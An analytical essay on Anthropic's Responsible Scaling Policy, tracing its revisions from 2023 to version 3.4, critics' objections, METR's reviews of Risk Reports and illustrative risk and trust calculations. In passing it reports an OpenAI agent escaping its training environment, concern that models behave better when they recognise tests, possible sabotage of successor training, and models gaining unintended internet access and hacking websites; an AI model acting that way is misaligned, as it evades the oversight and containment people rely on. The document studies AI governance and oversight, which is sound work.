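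The mathematician Olle Häggström is dismissive of Amodei's plan. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the plan to slowing down to 50. The second essay convinced him that he should have written 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full-scale RSI from the dangerous level. Six waiting periods of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. That could be a useful part of the time alignment researchers need if they need only a few more months with strong models, but it is far too little if AI development has to stop.

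A commenter under StanislavKrym's post used made-up odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly, and 60 percent when anyone else does, the commenter argued, then stopping alone is a bad bet, and it is quite rational for Anthropic to keep pace with the others while asking everyone to slow down. The argument depends on the 20-point gap, for which there is no good evidence. It also assumes that the others would go just as fast if Anthropic stopped. If they slowed down after losing a strong rival, their odds would improve.

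OpenAI has also slowed down somewhat, but not clearly because of Anthropic. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay began two months later, so it can't have caused the pause. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI exceeds human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. It didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

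The two companies now agree in public on a good deal, which is probably worth more than either one's delay. Neither has given up on developing AI further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and lists competition among the drivers of progress. There is less evidence either way about Google, and no comparable public sign that it has slowed its training in response to Anthropic.

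### An illustrative estimate

A small calculation shows how these pieces bear on Anthropic's net impact. The numbers are illustrative and come from nobody's research. Suppose each month by which powerful AI arrives earlier adds *a* percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic brings it forward by *m* months, and its safety work, including any good influence on rivals, removes *s* points. Then

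net impact = *s* − *a* × *m*.

Suppose each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points of risk (*a*) and Anthropic's safety work removes 1 point (*s*). The two effects cancel if Anthropic has brought powerful AI forward by ten months. At six months, the acceleration adds 0.6 points, so risk is 0.4 points lower overall. At twelve months, it adds 1.2 points, so risk is 0.2 points higher.

Two people who agree on this formula can still reach opposite answers with inputs that are all defensible:

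| Assumption | *a* (points per month) | *m* (months) | *s* (points) | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate acceleration | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.4 safer |
| Twice the acceleration | 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 0.2 worse |
| Rivals would have supplied most of it anyway | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 safer |
| Lost time is much more costly | 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 worse |
| The safety work achieves little | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 worse |
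| Rivals adopt the safety work widely | 0.1 | 12 | 3 | 1.8 safer |

Whether someone else would have taken Anthropic's place affects *m*. Samin's pessimism about alignment is a reason for a very small *s*, and the race to the top is a reason for a large one. The figures on spending, rankings and releases bear only on *m*, and they are compatible with anything from very little acceleration to a good deal. Showing that Anthropic sped up the field by, say, four months would therefore not show that it did harm, because that also depends on *s*.

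The same arithmetic applies to the recent slowing measures. At 0.1 points a month, the two or three days that Lifland credits to the pretraining delay come to less than 0.01 points, and two to four weeks from the waiting period would come to between about 0.05 and 0.1. Moving a hundred engineers to safety work would count under *s* and could easily matter more than either delay if they found something useful.

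The formula doesn't account for when the months were lost, which could matter more than anything in the table. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, each month lost because of Anthropic now adds much more risk than each month that Claude 3 may have taken away. Suppose Anthropic took away ten early months, which added 0.02 points of risk each, and three recent ones, which added 0.3 each. The total is 0.2 points from the early months plus 0.9 from the recent ones, or 1.1 points. That is slightly more than the 1 point of risk removed by safety work, and most of it comes from the three recent months.

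His case for pacing therefore makes his own company's speed harder to justify. If an extra year now would cut the risk by, for example, 3 points, each extra month would cut it by a quarter of a point, and safety work that cuts it by 1 point makes up for only four months of acceleration. Critics who think the early years did most of the damage, on the other hand, need to explain what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. Some answer that governments and the public could have used it to decide whether to allow the race at all.

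## The Responsible Scaling Policy and its changes up to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of the RSP on 19 September 2023, three years before Amodei asked the whole industry to pace itself (Anthropic, 2023). It consisted largely of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place or stop if a model reached a specified capability. The company borrowed the approach from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR.

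The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events that a model directly caused, that would not have happened without it, and that were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### How the first version worked

Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which might know something about bioweapons but were too unreliable to be very useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

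Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures protected a model from theft, and Anthropic had to have them ready before training it. Deployment measures limited misuse and had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, security had to be strong enough that criminals were unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and that theft would be significantly expensive even for a state. The model also had to withstand tests in which world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get serious help from it.

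For the autonomy threshold, for example, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spread to badly secured machines on a test network, and another was to retrain an open model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and passed if it succeeded at least once. It reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic set this bar low on purpose. A model that succeeds on one try in ten, on average, has about a 65 percent chance of passing a given task.

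Anthropic promised to run such tests every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The company aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning at 1 unit of effective compute, the next test would come by 4 units, and the danger would begin at about 6.

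If a model reached the test's warning threshold and ASL-3 security was ready, training could continue. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic had to pause and investigate. It could resume training if it decided the test had been too cautious, wrote a better one and updated the policy. If the danger was real, training had to wait until the security was ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

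### Three revisions

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the end of 2025. Most of the criticism in the table comes from the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), Mikhail Samin, and a safety researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic.

| Date | Main changes | Anthropic's reason | Critics' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 (version 2.0) | New threshold for AI research; autonomy threshold downgraded; fewer fixed tests and methods | Fixed methods went out of date, and frequent deadlines made for rushed tests | Samin: Anthropic dropped promises without announcing it |
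| 31 March 2025 (version 2.1) | Two higher thresholds; no more promise to define tests for each level in advance | Capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels | Lovely: Anthropic then released a model under ASL-3 without keeping its original promise on ASL-4 |
| 14 May 2025 (version 2.2) | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Theft by the few employees capable of it adds little to the relevant risks | The researcher: Anthropic lowered the bar just before it had to clear it |

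### The October 2024 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was almost a new document. Anthropic now had to make a written case that each model was safely below the thresholds, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. If it couldn't make that case, it had to treat the model as dangerous. This put the burden of proof on the company but made compliance harder for outsiders to check. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decided whether the case was good enough.

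The autonomy threshold no longer triggered ASL-3. If a model could do the two-to-eight-hour tasks, Anthropic would now only do more testing and preparation, because it had concluded that this level of ability didn't need ASL-3 protection. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could replace one of its entry-level researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic also admitted to four shortfalls in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain did not design its tests to give the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It then changed the rule in three of the four cases, doubling the time between tests to six months, clearing up the ambiguity about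 replacing tasks, and dropping the requirement for a fixed margin.

Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering that it had been three days late, which few companies would do. But a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a breach by relaxing the rule, and outsiders can't easily tell when that is a sensible correction.

Anthropic explained these changes in the policy's changelog but left out others. In 2023 it had promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic later dropped this promise, as Samin complained. It still promised to rehearse a pause and prepare its staff for one, which is much cheaper than setting money aside.

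Anthropic also widened the policy's escape clause in October 2024, as GovAI notes. The first version allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under the new version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It had rejected very similar reasoning in 2023, when it wrote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make one from its own acceptable.

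In the new version, Anthropic promises to record any differences from the previous one in a changelog. The omissions were a lapse by that standard, whether or not the changes were good.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of that level. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations that began before the company knew it would need them. This is the best evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did.

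Lovely objected that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 but hadn't done so. The policy texts support only part of this. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests for them, before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 warning. In October 2024 it removed that wording without noting this in the changelog, but kept a weaker requirement to set the ASL-4 thresholds and test against them before *deploying* such a model.

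Anthropic set two of these thresholds in March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Opus 4. One was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and the other was for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic first stated in the changelog at that time that it would no longer define the tests for each level in advance. A copy of the changelog from early April already contains that statement, so Anthropic did not add it in response to Lovely's article.

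An Anthropic spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but replied that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee called the charge false and said the company had tested Opus 4 against the ASL-4 thresholds and published the details. The employee listed the ability to replace an entry-level researcher as one of those thresholds, although the policy required only ASL-3 security for it. If an employee could confuse the levels, outsiders would probably struggle to follow them too.

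Lovely was right that Anthropic had abandoned the original promise. But the practical loss was smaller than the article first suggested, because the thresholds existed before the release. Anthropic had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards, though the detailed form of its 2023 promise had not covered those.

### Insiders and the release of Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had previously promised ASL-3 controls against "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now promised them only against "basic insider risk". The policy defined basic insiders as people who have no access to the systems that process model weights and can't request it, and it classed all other insiders as sophisticated, regardless of their skill.

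In the changelog, Anthropic argued that large numbers of amateurs would be more likely to get dangerous biological help through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than through a stolen copy of the model. It added that few employees could steal the model. For models that could automate junior researchers' work, it was mainly worried about the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the model.

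The researcher who criticised the change replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had such access, and that they might be a large share of the technical staff. Organised criminals often break in by hacking an employee's account, so a company that doesn't guard against insiders may also be exposed to outsiders. A stolen model that can do research could help a less careful developer move faster. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models much stronger than Opus 4.

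Anthropic's argument is reasonable for bioweapons but weak for AI research, since someone who stole a model capable of AI research would gain much of its value. The timing also suggests that Anthropic adjusted the requirement to fit its existing security. The researcher suspected that Anthropic might have been breaking the old rule before changing it, but acknowledged that temporary measures could have kept it compliant. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied. The researcher also thought that the immediate danger from Opus 4 was modest and that other companies had worse security commitments.

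### Which changes loosened the policy

| Change | Effect | Difference in the text |
|---|---|---|
| "ASL" now means a set of safeguards (2024) | Clarified | Anthropic had also used it for models |
| Threshold for AI research (2024) | Tightened | The first version had only an early guess that this might belong in ASL-4 |
| Written case in place of fixed tests (2024) | Mixed | Greater burden on Anthropic, but more room for judgement |
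| Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint (2024) | Loosened | It no longer triggers ASL-3 |
| Testing schedule and margin (2024) | Loosened | Six months, not three; no fixed margin |
| Attacks by states (2024) | Loosened | ASL-3 no longer covers state programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Money for a pause (2024) | Loosened | Anthropic drops the promise |
| Escape clause (2024) | Loosened | A reckless competitor is enough; it need not be an extreme emergency |
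| Oversight (2024) | Tightened | Outside review of procedures about once a year; protection for staff who report breaches |
| Split of the AI research threshold (2025) | Mixed | Firmer security for the higher part; only ASL-3 for the lower part |
| Tests for the next level (2025) | Loosened | Anthropic reviews its thresholds when it upgrades safeguards, with no duty to write the tests in advance |
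| Insiders (2025) | Loosened | ASL-3 covers only "basic" insider risk |

Anthropic described the change on state attackers as a clarification, but the 2023 policy had required theft to be expensive even for states. The changes that tightened the policy mostly added procedures or new things to test for, while those that loosened it mostly removed requirements that could have slowed the company down or cost it money. A few of the old rules were probably bad. Testing every three months, for example, may well have produced worse tests. Still, the mid-2025 policy was less likely than the 2023 policy to force an expensive delay.

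### Who could change the policy

Anthropic never claimed that the policy was permanent. Under the first version, the board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. From October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust, which had no veto under this clause. Anthropic had to publish a new version before it took effect but didn't have to give any minimum notice.

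Co-founder Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer at the time of the rewrite, according to the company's LessWrong announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Kaplan and Amodei could therefore propose changes to the rules, and also decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate.

Lovely asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can retract it. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", and cited the approval process. That process prevents one executive from changing the policy on a whim, but it doesn't require the consent of anyone outside Anthropic's governance.

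Many readers took the policy as binding, and Anthropic gave them good reason to. It wrote in bold type that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety work fell behind, and it described the amendment process as a way to make mostly incremental updates. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger said the strategy was to "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP".

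GovAI thinks the escape clause always made the pause commitment conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. Someone who read every footnote could have known that the company might release itself from the promise, but people deciding in 2023 whether to work there would more likely have remembered the sentence in bold. Anthropic abandoned that sentence with version 3 in February 2026.

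## Version 3 of the policy and what it says about trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It describes the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need, but presents them as measures for the whole industry to adopt and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

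Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful of them set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### What Anthropic promises alone

The new policy lists four dangers. For each, it lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and those that Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should adopt.

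| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it makes catastrophe much more likely |
| A model helps expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, but against well-funded attackers |
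| A model sabotages sensitive work, such as the training of its successors | Report publicly on its abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | A strong argument that it won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
| A model automates research or dramatically speeds it up | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, alignment tests, a public report with outside review | A strong argument covering state attackers, dangerous goals in the model, and insiders up to the chief executive |

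GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had nothing similar. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The old policy required security against theft by states for more dangerous models, while the new one only recommends it. But Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

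Version 3 keeps part of the promise to pause in an appendix on "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may never have the lead that the first condition requires.

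Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that the company may change but publicly grades itself on. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them.

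Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover every public model and any internal models that could pose significant extra risk. They must describe the risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

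Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusion for themselves. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

### Later versions and the compliance framework

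Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it explained that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the trust ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers. This was the most useful change because it gave a body other than management the power to start a review. Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

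Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. By then Anthropic had promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public reports, but it had also reduced what its own staff could see. Version 3.0 promised the unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy. That minimum is less than 4 percent of the staff Anthropic had by September. The reduced access matters because version 3.0 relied on employees to object if the public report hid too much.

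Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. It lists the framework beside the RSP on its transparency page and tested its Mythos 5 model under both. The RSP describes itself as voluntary and leaves the statutory definitions of catastrophe to the framework.

Anthropic has a practical reason to keep two documents, since laws differ and a single policy that met them all would be unwieldy. But state laws require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the split lets Anthropic put its more ambitious promises in the document it doesn't present as its way of complying with the law. Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has nothing binding on the internal use of models is therefore more serious, because the RSP's promises are also weakest on internal use.

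### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and published his reasons for it the day it came out. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic.

Karnofsky says he wanted such policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never his main goal. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for when reckless rivals rushed ahead. A company that used it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and he wishes it hadn't.

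He thinks the old policy worked best when its goals were difficult but achievable. ASL-3 required models to be hard to trick. Meeting that requirement took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. He is less sure that it was worth all the effort.

The higher levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, a model would cross thresholds that implied protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide this in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so tightly that it would amount to much the same thing. He thought either would be a bad idea for Anthropic. The prospect of such measures also gave the staff assessing a model's dangers a reason to conclude that it had not crossed the threshold.

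He also thinks a pause would have failed as a warning. Nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, despite a well-funded trial. He argues that a company that paused on such evidence would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He compares the situation to a race, in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has written some down privately, but he doesn't trust himself to define them well enough for a binding promise.

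Critics asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky grants that waiting would not have been obviously wrong. But he says teams had to know whether to plan for achievable safeguards or ideal ones, and he did not want to write Risk Reports under constant pressure to conclude that every model was below a threshold. He had pushed for the change since February 2025, and he cites the year it took as evidence that Anthropic can't revise the policy whenever it likes.

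His argument about incentives is strong, and GovAI accepts it: if a rule makes an honest finding ruinous, it will tend to produce dishonest findings. He is less convincing on politics. He treats the lack of political will as a fact that Anthropic has to work around, but several readers replied that Anthropic could help to change it. One wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei still hasn't said so, but seven months later he called for the whole industry to slow down, so Anthropic evidently hadn't tried everything in February.

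Another reader challenged Karnofsky's claim that no government had come close to requiring a pause. The reader said that under the European Union's code of practice, companies should proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, and that every major developer had said it would comply. But the code leaves much of that judgement to the companies, so it is some way from forcing a company to stop.

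### What employees had told outsiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast. The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

Habryka had gone to them about the disputed promise not to push the frontier. He recalls that in almost every conversation they contrasted it with the RSP, which they said was explicit and which he should absolutely hold Anthropic to. They told him that the company might revise the details as it learned more, but nobody said that it would keep the policy only if its competitors adopted similar ones. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found clear and consistent.

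Others remembered the policy similarly. One critic wrote that employees had strongly defended the if-then structure, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. He had mostly seen people quote Evan Hubinger, who thinks they misread him. Hubinger says someone had complained that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, and he was answering that it did. He adds that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming law, which he now thinks is very unlikely.

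Habryka thinks this misses the point. He argues that if the leaders can rewrite the conditions whenever they disagree with them, a pause depends mainly on whether they want one. He would have accepted a document that said Anthropic currently intended to follow certain rules and might change its mind.

He also blames the policy for where the AI safety community put its effort. In 2023 some people wanted to press governments to slow AI down directly, and others preferred to develop tests for dangerous abilities and get companies to promise safeguards if the tests found them. He guesses that about 60 percent of the community's talent and money went into the second plan. At least one other participant thought he overstated this. Karnofsky replied that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown, so pressing for one would probably have done worse.

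Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader searched for a written prediction of this and couldn't find one. Another remembered Yudkowsky making several such predictions to Anthropic's staff at a 2024 conference, in front of perhaps thirty people. This is decent evidence that he made the prediction, though weaker for anyone who wasn't there.

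METR had more at stake than most because it helped invent these policies. Someone senior there said that METR might once have emphasized conditional commitments more, but that its purpose had stayed fairly constant. That purpose was to work out how dangerous current AI systems are and to be an independent body that can tell the world. METR then acted on it by reviewing Anthropic's new reports.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

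Critics of version 3 make three charges: that Anthropic broke a promise, that the new policy is worse, and that the change shows that its leaders are untrustworthy. Each charge needs its own evidence, and a person can reasonably accept one and reject the others.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it led people to believe and whether it then did something else, not on whether the change was wise. The best evidence would be messages from the time in which employees with some authority described the policy as binding. Habryka offers recollections instead, but he reports many separate conversations, and they fit what Anthropic put in writing, including the bolded sentence committing it to pause.

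The text allowed Anthropic to change the policy through a set procedure, which Anthropic followed. It also included the escape clause, but Anthropic didn't claim that any rival had triggered it. Mowshowitz describes the old arrangement as an exception for emergencies, and the new one as a willingness to reach dangerous thresholds first. He accepts that dropping a bad commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly later, but he still considers this a broken promise and says it will make other companies and governments slower to trust the next promise.

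He is probably right. Someone who tells a friend "hold me to this" has made a promise, even if a document lets them change the terms. It is less clear whether Anthropic's leaders authorised or knew about everything employees said. If they knew, they had more than two years to correct the impression.

### Is the new policy worse?

Critics who say version 3 is worse have to show that Anthropic would have behaved more safely under version 2.2. The old policy would have been much safer if the company had stopped at the next threshold. If it would have used the escape clause, or persuaded itself that no model had reached the threshold, little has been lost. GovAI thought a pause was unlikely under either version. This is one reason it came to view the new version more favourably after a negative first reaction. Karnofsky also believes that companies weren't going to take the most demanding steps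 alone, whatever their policies said.

The more certain it is that Anthropic would never have paused, the less the new policy gives up, but the more misleading the old promise was. Anthropic's supporters therefore can't easily use the same fact to defend both the new policy and the old promise.

One critic objected more broadly that at least one developer should have to prove its models safe before releasing them, because otherwise releasing models without proof becomes normal. GovAI suggested modest promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals. So even someone who agrees that Anthropic had to replace the old policy can think that the new one promises too little.

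Anthropic has since slowed down without having promised to, delaying a pretraining run in November. This counts slightly in favour of flexibility. But the company chose the timing and length, so the delay doesn't show what it would do if a pause were much more expensive.

### The Risk Reports so far

The new policy also depends on whether its reports are any good. METR has tested this more closely than anyone.

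Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic issued a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR worried most that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, which would make Anthropic's alignment results less reliable. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

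Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, was worse. Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

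METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The lowest chance participants could choose was "less than 50 percent", so if all 16 had thought the chance was 49 percent, Anthropic would have recorded 16 reassuring answers. Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

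METR also pointed out a gap in the reasoning. AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction, so showing that AI can't do the whole job doesn't show that the danger is low. METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report, but it agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the model's record in public use.

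So Anthropic reached the right answer with poor evidence. That did little harm with Opus 4.6, because others could check the answer by using the model. Poor evidence would be much more dangerous with a model that Anthropic used only internally.

The policy did not yet require this review, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting it. METR expected the company to correct its description of the survey. Anthropic had the right to block publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants to remove this veto from future reviews. While the veto remains, a favourable review is slightly weaker evidence, because readers can't be sure they would have seen an unfavourable one.

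Anthropic published an update on one model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in April and released its second full risk report on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Outsiders might never have heard of this model without the report. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

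The most embarrassing disclosure was that for eleven months Anthropic had run contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. These conversations amounted to 133 million exchanges (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the figure). The company had not noticed the problem when it wrote the February report, and it now downgraded the verdict it had given then. These filters were the clearest success that Karnofsky claimed for the old policy, but for part of the time that policy was in force, they did not cover the contractors' conversations.

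Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted he had been wrong to doubt the reports. He had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He was less impressed by the company's argument that it would notice if a model began to misbehave. By his account, Anthropic's tests had given models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and models had hacked real websites in three incidents. Casar complained that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its search only two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's reports could therefore be candid and still omit problems it hasn't found.

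The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't. METR later reviewed the section on automated research and, as with the first report, accepted the company's overall conclusion but disputed its reasoning. Someone who wanted the old policy to stop a dangerous model will find this a poor substitute, because a critical review doesn't require Anthropic to do anything. But the public now knows far more about the company's internal models and its mistakes than it did under the old rules.

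### What the change shows about Anthropic's leaders

Honest people sometimes make promises that they later have good reason to break, so a broken promise doesn't prove bad character. How much the revision should lower trust in Anthropic's leaders depends on how much more likely it was if they are untrustworthy than if they are trustworthy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, uses that comparison to calculate the change. The numbers below are illustrative.

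Suppose someone began 2026 with a 0.7 probability that the leaders are trustworthy. They think trustworthy leaders would have made this revision with probability 0.5, and untrustworthy ones with probability 0.9. After the revision, their trust should be

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.62 ≈ 0.56.

This is a real loss of trust, but not a collapse. Most of the disagreement is about the 0.5, and changing only that number gives very different results:

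| Chance that trustworthy leaders would have revised | Trust after the revision |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 |

Karnofsky's argument supports a high number. If the old rules distorted the company's judgement and would have achieved little, honest leaders would have wanted to change them. Habryka's testimony supports a low one, because honest leaders who knew that their staff had invited people to rely on the policy would have been much more reluctant to drop it, and might at least have apologised to those people first.

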